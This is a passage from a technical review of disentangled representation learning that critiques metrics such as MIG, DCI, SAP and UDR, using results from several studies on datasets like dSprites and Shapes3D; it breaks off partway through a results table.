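The share of variance in scores explained by the method ranges from 1% to 90% across metrics and datasets. The 1% is for the BetaVAE score on Cars3D. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (Cao, Nai and colleagues, 2022) tabulated the released results at each method's best strength, and all six methods averaged a perfect score, so there was hardly any variation to explain. The 90% is for the same metric on the version of dSprites with *The Scream* in the background, where AnnealedVAE did badly. One failing method can account for much of the variance even if the other five score the same. Similarly, on SmallNORB, AnnealedVAE averaged a MIG of 0.09 at its best strength, while the other five methods were all between 0.24 and 0.26.

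On dSprites the scores separate some methods. The two versions of DIP-VAE averaged 0.10 and 0.07 on MIG at their best strengths, compared with 0.18 to 0.35 for the other four methods, and they also ranked last on DCI disentanglement. This may be partly because Locatello and colleagues trained every method on batches of 64 images. The earlier DIP-VAE experiments used batches of 400, and DIP-VAE has to estimate a covariance matrix from each batch.

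### Choosing a model by its score

Someone who wants a disentangled model of unlabelled data has to choose a method, a strength and a training run, and cannot compute any of the standard scores. An obvious workaround is to find settings that do well on a labelled dataset such as dSprites and reuse them. Locatello and colleagues tested this by picking a metric, a dataset and a seed at random and finding the method and strength with the highest score. They then compared a model with those settings but another seed against a randomly chosen model. Over 10,000 trials, the chosen settings did at least as well as the random choice this often:

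| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Picking settings at random would succeed a little over half the time, because ties count as successes. The 81.9% success rate therefore shows that a score from a single run contains information about which settings are good. But this information is mostly specific to one dataset, since good settings transferred consistently only from dSprites to its coloured version.

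The fall from 81.9% to 62.1% is more troubling because only the metric changes, not the images. Tuning a model for a high MIG helps only modestly if a reader judges it by SAP.

Labels for the target dataset would make it possible to choose the best model, but anyone who has them could also use them in training. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full VAE objective or the total correlation, none of which need labels, could guide the choice instead. None consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues mention one possible remedy, a 2019 heuristic by Duan and colleagues that favours settings with stable results. Even with settings that work well on average, the choice of random seed would still be left to chance.

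### Agreement between metrics

All the metrics except Modularity and, in part, IRS ranked the models in similar orders on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions. Agreement was mild on the other datasets. The pairs that agreed most closely were the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which are computed in nearly the same way, and MIG and DCI disentanglement, although these two measure different properties.

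Locatello and colleagues traced the second pairing to how each metric builds its table of factors and code dimensions. When they fed the same table into every formula, MIG agreed most with SAP and DCI completeness, as expected since all three measure compactness, and less with DCI disentanglement. In ordinary use, MIG and SAP agree less because SAP's classifier gives many small, probably spurious entries. Tables built from tree-based importances and from mutual information can also indicate different faults in the same model. For the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI disentanglement, the tree-based importances suggested that object colour and size were the most entangled factors, while mutual information suggested viewing angle and wall colour. The researchers recommend using the DCI formula with both tables.

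Scores for modularity and compactness can also agree because of the models being tested. The VAEs in the study seldom spread one factor across several dimensions that encoded nothing else, so a modular code was usually compact as well. The scores might not agree for other models.

IRS should agree with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores when the factors are independent, but it didn't correlate strongly with either. Locatello and colleagues suspect this is due to how IRS is computed. One possible cause is that it uses the largest shift instead of an average.

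Carbonneau and colleagues found less agreement when they varied the models more. They trained β-VAEs on Cars3D and SmallNORB with six values of β, from 0.001 to 100, and six code sizes, from 2 to 64 dimensions. They ranked the 36 models by each metric and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was often weak and sometimes negative, even between metrics that target the same property. The seed cannot explain this, because they applied every metric to the same 36 models. However, most of the strong correlations had the same sign on both datasets.

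Cao and colleagues went further and added models that are not VAEs. Their main example is BYOL, a self-supervised method that learns by giving similar codes to two altered copies of the same image, such as two different crops. It has no decoder and normally needs a large code, in this case 1,000 dimensions. On SmallNORB, it beat all six VAE methods on three metrics and lost to all of them on two:

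| Metric | Averages of the six VAE methods | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | 0.61 to 0.85 | 0.97 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.81 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.16 to 0.35 | 0.51 |
| MIG | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.03 |
| SAP | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

This comparison is not quite fair, because Cao and colleagues computed BYOL's MIG and SAP after compressing its code to ten dimensions with principal component analysis, which mixes the original dimensions. The two halves of the table therefore describe different codes. The reversal is also less general than they suggest, since BYOL ranked first or second on all five metrics on dSprites but last or nearly last on all five on Shapes3D.

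Their test of an untrained network is more convincing. They took an encoder with random weights and a 1,000-dimensional code and scored it on dSprites. It got 0.83 on the BetaVAE score, 0.61 on the FactorVAE score and 0.20 on DCI disentanglement. A trained DIP-VAE-II with ten dimensions got 0.82, 0.59 and 0.12. With so many dimensions, a few will each happen to follow one factor fairly well, as in Joshi and colleagues' hand-built mixtures, and those few can raise all three scores.

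Cao and colleagues propose a replacement, MED, which applies the DCI formula to mutual information after scaling each factor's column to sum to 1. It gives the untrained encoder 0.04 and the DIP-VAE-II 0.15, ranking them correctly. However, MED may be biased against large codes. With 20 bins for the dimension, 20 for the factor and 10,000 images, a dimension of pure noise appears to have about 0.02 nats of information about the factor. A thousand such dimensions add up to 18 nats, six times the most a single perfect dimension can contain, so they would dominate the average. This bias alone could give the 1,000-dimensional encoder a low MED.

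### Blunt metrics or similar methods?

When several methods get overlapping scores, the metrics may be too coarse to detect a real difference, or the methods may learn nearly the same representations. The overlap alone can't show which explanation is right.

When the same models were scored twice using 10,000 labelled images, the metrics' rankings changed little, so most of the variation between seeds reflects differences between the trained models rather than noise in the scoring. Those differences may still be unimportant. Locatello and colleagues show two models that look about equally disentangled, although one has twice the MIG of the other.

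A metric can also be tested on models that ought to differ. Ada-GVAE, a weakly supervised method, learns from pairs of related images, so it should have an advantage over unsupervised VAEs. In the results that Cao and colleagues collected for Shapes3D, it scored 0.95 on DCI disentanglement, while the six VAE methods scored 0.50 to 0.78. The BetaVAE score could not show this difference because several of the unsupervised VAEs already had a perfect 1. On dSprites, Ada-GVAE's DCI disentanglement was 0.32, within the VAEs' range of 0.12 to 0.39, and it is unclear whether the metric or the method was at fault.

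Changing only one part of training gives a cleaner comparison. When Simon and colleagues removed a β-VAE's pressure towards orthogonal effects, scores on all five of their metrics fell. So the scores can separate methods that differ in something that matters for disentanglement.

Locatello and colleagues also checked whether the penalties in the six methods made the dimensions of the codes less dependent on one another, as intended. A stronger penalty generally did this for the sampled codes. But in the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, it made the dimensions of the encoder's means *more* dependent, and researchers normally use these means as the representation they score.

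The means can stay correlated when a method penalises correlation between the samples, probably because a strong penalty leaves some dimensions barely in use. Suppose the means of two such dimensions have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.009, so the penalty has almost nothing left to correct even though the means are still strongly correlated. DIP-VAE-I penalises correlation between the means directly and kept it low, but this did not improve its scores.

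This evidence suggests that the scores of unsupervised VAEs overlap largely because the methods encourage much the same property, which does not guarantee disentanglement. Some metrics also distinguish poorly between models, especially the BetaVAE score, which is often at or near its maximum. The most direct test would be to compare models on a task that disentanglement is supposed to help with. The metrics would be missing something if methods with equal scores differed reliably on the task, or measuring something irrelevant to it if models with different scores did equally well.

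### Learning from fewer examples

A common argument for disentanglement is that a later model should need fewer labelled examples if each factor already has its own dimension. Locatello and colleagues tested this on the simplest task available, predicting the factors from the code. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and measured average accuracy over all factors.

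Models with higher scores were generally more accurate on the dSprites datasets and, to some degree, on Shapes3D. Modularity was again the exception. The relationship was weaker or absent elsewhere, for example on Cars3D. Even where it held, disentanglement may not have caused the higher accuracy. A code that has lost some information about the factors will predict them less well and will tend to get a lower SAP or MIG, so the missing information may explain the relationship.

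To measure how few examples each model needed, they divided its accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000. A code that needs few examples should have a ratio close to 1. They found no reliable link between this ratio and any of the scores. The clearest exception was Shapes3D with boosted trees, where models with a higher MIG or DCI disentanglement did better with 100 examples.

The ratio is a poor measure, though, because a code that has lost most of the information can still score well. A code that gives 60% accuracy with 100 examples and 90% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.67, while a code that has lost most of the information and gives 30% and 32% has a ratio of 0.94. Locatello and colleagues noticed this with AnnealedVAE on the *Scream* images, where some models looked efficient because they were inaccurate however many examples they had. Comparing accuracy at 100 examples among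 codes with equal accuracy at 10,000 would avoid the problem.

The task may also be too easy to need disentanglement, since boosted trees can combine several dimensions. In the first version of the study, Locatello and colleagues knew of no compelling demonstration that disentangled codes were useful, but by 2020 they cited two. Van Steenkiste and colleagues (2019) had found that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning, in which a model must work out how factors change over a sequence of images. Locatello and other colleagues had found that it could limit the influence of a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, on predictions when nobody had recorded the attribute. These benefits correlated with some scores, such as DCI disentanglement and the FactorVAE score, but not all.

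### New combinations of familiar factors

If a code separates factors, a model should be able to handle combinations of them that were absent from its training data, just as someone who knows what purple and giraffes look like can recognise a purple giraffe. This is a harder test than predicting factors for familiar kinds of images, and two groups reached different conclusions from it.

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) started with models that were already highly disentangled. Ordinary VAEs didn't produce such models reliably enough, so they used a partly supervised task. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and must generate the first image with the shape of the second. The models they examined typically had a DCI-based score above 0.95 for the match between factors and dimensions.

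The training images left out certain combinations of shape with position or colour. In dSprites, squares never appeared in the right half of the image, although squares appeared on the left and other shapes on the right. In Shapes3D, the pill-shaped object never had a colour from the blue and purple half of the range. The models failed on the missing combinations, typically drawing an object in the right place or colour but with the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square.

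The decoder alone could have caused this by failing to draw an unfamiliar combination that the encoder had represented correctly. Montero and colleagues therefore examined where the encoder placed the new images. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the codes for these images were shifted towards those of combinations from training, and on MPI3D the shift was smaller. The errors remained when they removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values, so that each output had to represent one factor.

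The models did succeed when the two factors affected separate parts of the image. For example, they could correctly encode and draw scenes that paired floor and wall colours they had never seen together. Models can do this by learning one rule for the floor pixels and another for the wall pixels. Shape and position are harder because together they determine the same pixels. A decoder designed to handle position better could handle circles in a part of the image where it had never seen any, but it failed when the dataset contained two shapes and only one of them was missing from that part.

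Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, found that scores do predict performance on new combinations, and that a revised metric predicts it best. They criticised most older metrics for choosing the best dimension for each factor separately, which allows the same dimension to count as the best one for both size and colour. They also criticised most of them for examining one dimension at a time, which misses information that exists only in combination. For example, if a yes-or-no factor is "yes" exactly when two binary dimensions differ, the two dimensions together determine the factor, even though neither gives any information about it alone.

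Their two metrics start by pairing each factor with a different dimension so that the total mutual information is as high as possible, much as MCC does with correlations:

- **Single-neuron classification (SNC)** is the accuracy with which the paired dimension alone predicts the factor, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.
- **Neuron knockout (NK)** is the accuracy of a small neural network that predicts the factor from the whole code, minus its accuracy without the paired dimension.

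If a factor is stored only in its own dimension, both scores are high. For β-VAEs trained on Shapes3D, the network predicted the factors almost perfectly from the whole code, but SNC was only 20%, and removing the paired dimension lowered the network's accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Most of the information was therefore also available elsewhere in the code. Mahon and colleagues point out that this redundancy has an advantage, because a code that stores each factor in a single dimension loses the factor if that dimension fails.

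To test new combinations, they removed every image that had both a chosen shape and a chosen size. They trained a model on the remaining images, trained a classifier to read shape and size from the model's codes, and applied the classifier to the codes of the removed images. After adjustment for guessing, the models almost never got both factors right on dSprites or MPI3D. On Shapes3D, the best model, the semi-supervised PartedVAE, got both right 30% of the time. The same models did far better on randomly selected test images.

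Mahon and colleagues then correlated each metric with accuracy on the new combinations:

| Metric | All three datasets | Shapes3D only |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NK | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DCI completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| IRS | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The column for all three datasets favors any metric that happens to be higher on Shapes3D, because the models had much success only on that dataset. Comparing the metrics on Shapes3D alone is fairer, and there the advantage of the new metrics mostly disappears. SNC is barely ahead of DCI completeness and MIG, and NK is behind both. With only six models, a gap of 0.03 or 0.05 could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that compactness scores predicted success fairly well and that DCI disentanglement, which measures modularity, was the weakest predictor.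 Its weak result is surprising because modularity should keep an unfamiliar size from changing the code for shape.

The classifier may also cause some of the failures. If it never sees a small square in training, it can learn that small objects are not squares, and then misclassify small squares even if the code is perfect. Mahon and colleagues think this unlikely because a linear classifier, which they expected to be less able to learn such a rule, did even worse. But the linear classifier was also less accurate on familiar combinations, so its result is only weak evidence against this explanation. Montero and colleagues avoided the problem in the experiments where they examined the codes directly.

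Mahon and colleagues say their result contradicts Montero and colleagues (2020), who found no relationship between disentanglement and success on new combinations. They object that the earlier study judged models by their output images, which depend on the decoder as well as the code. The 2022 experiments address this objection by testing the encoder. The 2022 results are also compatible with the correlations on Shapes3D, because among models that mostly do badly, those with higher scores can do somewhat better, and a model with a nearly perfect score can still fail when two factors affect the same pixels. Mahon and colleagues also tested MTD, a fully supervised model, which never got both factors right on new combinations after adjustment for guessing. Their correlations appear to exclude it.

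A high score on combinations of factor values seen in training doesn't guarantee that the same dimensions will represent the same factors in new combinations. An evaluator can test this by leaving some combinations out of training, fitting the metric's predictor on codes for the others, and measuring its error on the ones left out.

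## What happens when the data change

Leaving combinations out of the training data removes only one of the conveniences of the standard datasets. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that the factors are perfectly independent in dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D. Most of these datasets also contain every combination of factor values, and nothing varies in their images except the recorded factors. Ordinary data usually lack all three features.

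In 2018, Burgess and colleagues wrote that nobody knew why the dimensions of a β-VAE line up with factors that people find intuitive. Later experiments that altered the data suggest that the datasets explain much of this alignment.

### Distances between images

Michlo, Klein and James proposed one explanation in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2023), based on the noise that a VAE adds to its codes. The noise spreads each image's codes over a bell curve. If the curves for two images overlap, the decoder sometimes outputs the second image when given a code drawn for the first. The size of this error is the reconstruction loss between the two images. The KL penalty keeps the curves overlapping, so training can't eliminate these errors, but it can make them smaller by giving similar images neighbouring codes.

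What counts as similar depends on the loss, which in most VAEs compares two images pixel by pixel. Michlo and colleagues call the loss between two images their perceived distance. They found that in the standard datasets it corresponds closely to the distance between the images' factor values. For example, a heart that moves slightly to the right still covers most of its old pixels, and covers fewer as it moves further. Cars3D was a partial exception, which may help explain why models tend to do worse on it. In a trained β-VAE, the distances between codes followed the perceived distances.

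If this explanation is right, VAEs should fail on a dataset where perceived distances contain no information about the factors. Michlo and colleagues built such a dataset, XYSquares, in which each 64-by-64-pixel image contains a red, a green and a blue square. Each square is 8 pixels wide and can occupy any cell of an 8-by-8 grid. The six factors are the squares' x- and y-positions, and the dataset includes all 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations. The factors are independent, and a person could easily describe any image.

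When the red square moves to another cell, 64 pixels lose their red and 64 others gain it. The squared difference is therefore 128, no matter how far or in which direction the square moves. Under a pixel-by-pixel loss, all 64 cells are equally far apart, so the loss doesn't indicate which cells share a row or column.

Both the β-VAE and the weakly supervised Ada-GVAE scored extremely poorly on XYSquares by MIG and DCI disentanglement, even at their best settings. Michlo and colleagues then moved the grid positions closer together without changing their number, and scores rose as the spacing shrank. At a spacing of 1 pixel, a shift of k steps along one axis changes 16k pixels, so the perceived distance is proportional to the number of steps. At a spacing of 7, a shift of one step along an axis changes 112 pixels, and every longer shift changes 128.

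They also restored the scores on the original images by changing the loss:

new loss = L(x, x̂) + α · L( blur(x), blur(x̂) )

Here L is the usual loss, x is the image and x̂ is its reconstruction. The blur averages each colour over a 63 by 63 pixel window, which spreads every square across most of the image. Nearby squares then overlap more than distant ones. Both models improved greatly, but the researchers chose the blur because they knew the factors were positions. They conclude that a researcher has to supply this kind of knowledge, and that disentanglement in VAEs is largely accidental.

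The experiments are strong evidence that the data and the loss matter, since the same factors were easy or hard to learn depending on pixel distances. But Michlo and colleagues go too far when they call the field's focus on regularisation misplaced. As they note, rotating a code doesn't change the distances between its points, so distances alone can't explain why each factor gets its own dimension. Simon and colleagues' experiment also showed that the encoder's noise matters even when the data stay the same.

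### Small changes to every image

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, propose an explanation for the missing step. Noise in a code dimension harms reconstruction more if a small change in that dimension alters many pixels. A VAE can therefore lower its loss by aligning its dimensions with the directions in which images vary most and adding the least noise there. Principal component analysis finds such directions for a whole dataset, whereas a nonlinear VAE finds them separately in each neighbourhood of similar images. Zietlow and colleagues prove the connection for a simplified linear VAE and use it as a guide to nonlinear VAEs.

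Their hypothesis is that these directions happen to match the factors in the standard datasets. They tested it by adding a faint pattern to each image:

1. Train β-VAEs from several random seeds, and keep the models with the highest and lowest MIG.
2. Freeze both encoders, and train a new network that turns an image's factor values into a pattern to add to the image.
3. Adjust the pattern so that the altered image is easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
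4. Train new models on the altered images.

The pattern depends only on the existing factors, so the altered dataset has the same factors, still independent and complete. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same size. The average MIG over ten seeds was:

| Method | Shapes3D: original | Shapes3D: pattern | Shapes3D: noise | dSprites: original | dSprites: pattern | dSprites: noise |
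|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The last two methods, SlowVAE and permutation contrastive learning (PCL), also use the order of images in a sequence. Of the two, only SlowVAE is a VAE.

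On Shapes3D, the pattern cut every VAE's MIG by more than half, while the noise did not reduce it. PCL did as well as before, so the factors could still be recovered from the altered images, at least by a method with information about time. SlowVAE also had this information but failed.

The dSprites results are weaker evidence, because noise alone lowered the MIG of all four VAEs and lowered FactorVAE's more than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that dSprites images differ so little that noise hides the less prominent factors, such as orientation. The size of the effect also depends on the metric. On Shapes3D, the pattern lowered the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement from 0.73 to 0.43, but noise alone lowered it to 0.56.

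Retuning the models mostly didn't help. Stronger regularisation restored some scores, but only when a model used fewer dimensions than there were factors, and the researchers excluded those runs.

Zietlow and colleagues optimised this pattern against particular models, so it is unlikely to arise by chance. The experiment therefore shows that a high score on Shapes3D depends on image details unrelated to the factors, but not how VAEs would perform on natural images. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the same helpful structure.

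### Correlated and causally linked factors

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to test whether existing methods learn separate dimensions for two correlated factors. They use height and foot size to explain why someone might want this. Tall people tend to have long feet, but we can imagine a tall person with small feet.

For the unsupervised part of the study, they trained the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues, but drew the training images so that two factors, c₁ and c₂, tended to rise together:

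p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

The constant α adjusts for the factors' different ranges, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. All other factors stayed independent.

Correlated factors are a problem for VAEs because code dimensions are independent under the prior. A model with one dimension for height and another for foot length would therefore vary the two independently, generating combinations that rarely occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that such a model can't fit correlated data as well as an entangled one can. In practice, many models learned one dimension along which both factors increase together and another for deviations from that trend.

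To measure this, they computed how important each dimension is for predicting each factor, and found the highest importance threshold at which a shared dimension still links two factors. A higher value means that the pair is more entangled. The table gives the average for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
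|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and x-position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: the arm's two rotations | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets, where the uncorrelated pairs were already more entangled.

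Träuble and colleagues found that standard metrics computed over all the factors did not reveal when a model mixed two correlated ones. Of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated Shapes3D data, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size and viewing angle in two of its dimensions. A model that separates the other factors well can have a good average despite one bad pair. Scores for individual pairs would show the mixing. This averaging problem is separate from the way correlation inflates MCC.

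The entangled codes were still useful. The best-scoring model could reconstruct objects whose size and viewing angle never occurred together in training, and the codes for these objects continued the pattern of the codes for familiar ones. This result is more encouraging than those of Montero and colleagues, but it concerns different factors and relies on close inspection of individual models.

A little supervision also helped. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression on the two entangled dimensions reduced the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17. The regression worked less well for factors without a natural order, such as colour. Weakly supervised models, which learned from pairs of images differing in one factor, often got a perfect DCI score despite the correlation.

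Factors can also be causally linked. In *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025) used a simulation in which the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. They did not compute IRS for this simulation because moving the light should move the shadow, and IRS would penalise a model for representing that effect.

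LANCA, a method by Ong and colleagues that models causal links, got a MIG of only 0.17 on the pendulum images, compared with 0.31 for FactorVAE. Ong and colleagues say this is to be expected because MIG rewards independence. That can't be the whole explanation, because a supervised method that also models causal links got 0.59 on the same images.

The metrics disagreed even more on CANDLE, a set of photorealistic renderings in which some objects are too large for some of the indoor scenes. Ong and colleagues emphasise that LANCA had the best IRS, 0.80, but its MIG was 0.02, which suggests that no single dimension captures much of any factor. They also used the true factors to choose each method's settings, which someone with unlabelled data couldn't do.

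### From simulation to photographs

With MPI3D, researchers can train a model on simulated images and score it on photographs, or the reverse. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues found that most VAE methods disentangled about equally well and that representations learned in simulation transferred rather poorly to photographs, according to the summary by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*.

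Shen and colleagues obtained similar results with the FactorVAE score, for β-TCVAE and for their own weakly supervised method, DEAR:

| Trained on | Scored on | β-TCVAE | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic simulation | Realistic simulation | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Realistic simulation | Photographs | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Photographs | Realistic simulation | 0.34 | 0.56 |

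Guessing among seven factors would score about 0.14, so the models kept some of their structure after the switch. The photographs were no harder than the simulation when a model trained on them directly. The problem therefore seems to have been the change between training and testing, although Michlo and colleagues cite Gondal and colleagues as evidence that VAEs do badly on real-world data. This makes it risky to train a model in simulation and expect it to disentangle real scenes, even when the simulation is realistic and has the same factors.

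The photographs are a mild test of realism, though, because they have the same independent factors and complete grid as the simulations.

### Factors taken from tags and recordings

Researchers need another source of factor values when no program generated the data. Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, took theirs from descriptions of products. A recommender system represents each user by a code computed from the films, books or other items the user has chosen. For three of their four datasets, the researchers grouped the 100 most common tags or categories into 20 clusters. A user belongs to a cluster if at least half of the user's items do. For the fourth, children's books on GoodReads, they used the names of readers' bookshelves, after merging similar names and dropping uninformative ones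 such as "to-read".

This assumes that the clusters are what distinguishes one person's taste from another's. It also makes the score depend on the number of clusters, the 50% threshold and the choice of shelves. With 20 clusters, lowering the threshold from 50% to 40% could change many users' factor values without changing the model.

Dervishaj and colleagues tried to reproduce the only earlier study they knew of that had computed disentanglement scores for recommenders. That study reported a DCI disentanglement of 0.75 for a β-VAE on the MovieLens film ratings and 0.48 on GoodReads. They got 0.13 and 0.11. (Their comparison with the earlier study lists 0.19 for MovieLens, but their full results give that value for another dataset, Yelp.) Changing the type of classifier didn't remove the difference, and the earlier study's code was unavailable. They suspect the scores differed partly because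 the two studies derived the factors differently.

Methods designed to disentangle had no consistent advantage. PureSVD, a simple matrix factorisation not designed to disentangle, had the highest DCI disentanglement on two of the four datasets and the highest completeness on all four. Disentanglement also had no consistent relationship with recommendation quality.

The study's main positive finding is that DCI scores correlate with two measures of interpretability, LIME-global and SHAP-global, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.95. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Dervishaj and colleagues applied them to the classifiers that predict a user's factors from the code, then averaged the results into one profile of important dimensions per factor. The interpretability score is the average difference between the factors' profiles.

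DCI disentanglement and the interpretability score use the same classifiers, and both reward them for relying on different dimensions. With two factors and two dimensions, for example, both scores are 1 if each factor's classifier uses its own dimension, and 0 if both classifiers use the two dimensions equally. A strong correlation between the scores is therefore close to guaranteed, and it gives almost no evidence about what people can interpret, since no users took part.

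Robotics offers recorded factors of a different kind. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDLAM*, trained a latent action model, which looks at two consecutive video frames and computes a code for what changed between them. Their model divides this code into four groups of dimensions, while earlier models use a single block. They report the following scores on 5,000 transitions from videos of robots:

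| Model | Modularity | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDLAM | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| MVP-LAM, the best of five earlier models | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Yang and colleagues call these scores label-free, meaning only that the model trained without labels. They computed the scores using seven recorded quantities as factors, six for the movement of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. This assumes that the robot's movements are the right way to divide up what changes in a video. The model is also supposed to separate camera motion and object movement, which the seven factors do not include.

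The comparison also favours GDLAM because Yang and colleagues score each earlier model's code as one group. Their Modularity score first pools the information within a group, so a single group that is equally informative about all seven factors scores 0, even if each of its dimensions follows only one factor.

Another test, by Yang and colleagues, needs no factor labels. They changed one group at a time and measured the effect on the others, which was 0.05 for GDLAM and at least 0.24 for the earlier models. Those models have no groups, so they had to split each code in half arbitrarily. They also acknowledge that GDLAM's groups may not correspond to concepts people would recognise.

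### A vision-language model as annotator

Tags and recordings exist for only some data. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, instead use a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in words. Their benchmark covers six datasets of video, audio and other time series, and the vision-language model handles the video. It has two jobs:

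- As a tagger, it looks at unlabelled videos and proposes factors, such as hair colour, along with their possible values, such as blonde, grey and brown.
- As a judge, it identifies the value of each factor in videos that the model under test has generated.

To score a model with the judge, the evaluator swaps the dimensions assigned to an attribute such as hair colour between two videos and decodes the results. If the code is disentangled, the judge should detect that the people have exchanged hair colours and that nothing else has changed. Evaluators previously had to train a separate classifier for each dataset to check this.

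The evaluator also has to know which dimensions belong to which factor, and researchers often matched them by hand. Barami and colleagues automated this step, either by training a predictor for each factor or by swapping dimensions and asking a judge what changed. For one existing model, automatic matching gave a score of 0.70 on the swapping test, and manual matching gave 0.69.

This approach has an advantage over using a simulator's settings, because a model trained on human language is likely to list properties that people have words for. But it adds the assumption that the model detects the properties that matter and identifies them reliably. If the tagger omits lighting, a dimension that mixes lighting with hair colour can pass every test. The judge might also mislabel a blurry output, and that error would lower the code's score.

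Barami and colleagues checked the accuracy of the tagger and judge on synthetic and real-world videos, and report that the approach is effective. The synthetic videos are the firmest test because their true labels are known. However, they include simple shapes and small animated characters, whose properties are easy to name, so agreement with their labels is weaker evidence that the tagger and judge are accurate on subtle properties of real faces, such as the intensity of a smile.

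### Scores without labels

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan et al., 2019) introduced unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), which scores models by how well they agree with one another instead of using labels. UDR compares models trained with the same settings but different random seeds. A model scores high if its dimensions match those of the others one to one, ignoring order and sign. The assumption is that disentangled models resemble one another, while entangled models each mix the factors differently.

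Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models from six VAE methods. It worked reliably across three datasets, often ranking models more accurately than four supervised metrics, and it helped predict performance on later tasks in two domains. They see another advantage in that UDR doesn't require choosing one official list of factors. If hue and brightness describe the images as well as red, green and blue do, UDR can accept either set.

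The impossibility theorem limits UDR as it does other label-free scores. Agreement can show that a method reliably learns the same description of the data, but a person might still choose a different one.

Zietlow and colleagues also found a case that casts doubt on the assumption. They inspected four of their most entangled β-VAEs on Shapes3D, and all four mixed wall colour and viewing angle in nearly the same way. Two dimensions formed a plane in which direction from the centre gave the colour and distance gave the viewing angle. This is a sensible way to represent hue, which is circular, but neither dimension has a simple meaning on its own. If several seeds orient the plane in the same way, UDR could give these models a high score.

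The patterned images could mislead UDR more seriously, because they were designed to push training toward the entangled solution with every seed. Agreement between models might then stay high even as their match to the factors fell sharply.

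## Scores compared with inspection by eye

Because agreement between models can mislead, as can scores against labels, many researchers also look at latent traversals. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025), for example, examines a Shapes3D traversal row by row. Only the viewing angle changes in the third row, as desired, but several properties change at once in the first, so the code is not yet disentangled.

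Several groups have compared scores with impressions from visual inspection and found cases where the two disagree. In most of these cases, the researchers themselves inspected models they had trained or chosen.

### Six methods and five metrics

Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, trained six kinds of VAE on the "toy" simulation in MPI3D. One of them, Info-VAE, was not among the six methods that Locatello and colleagues compared. To combine five metrics with different scales, Abdi and colleagues divided each score by the highest in its column and added the results. The last column gives the total without IRS.

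| Method | DCI | FactorVAE score | SAP | MIG | IRS | Sum | Sum without IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.392 | 0.458 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.646 | 4.706 | 3.7 |
| FactorVAE | 0.389 | 0.449 | 0.136 | 0.203 | 0.577 | 4.611 | 3.7 |
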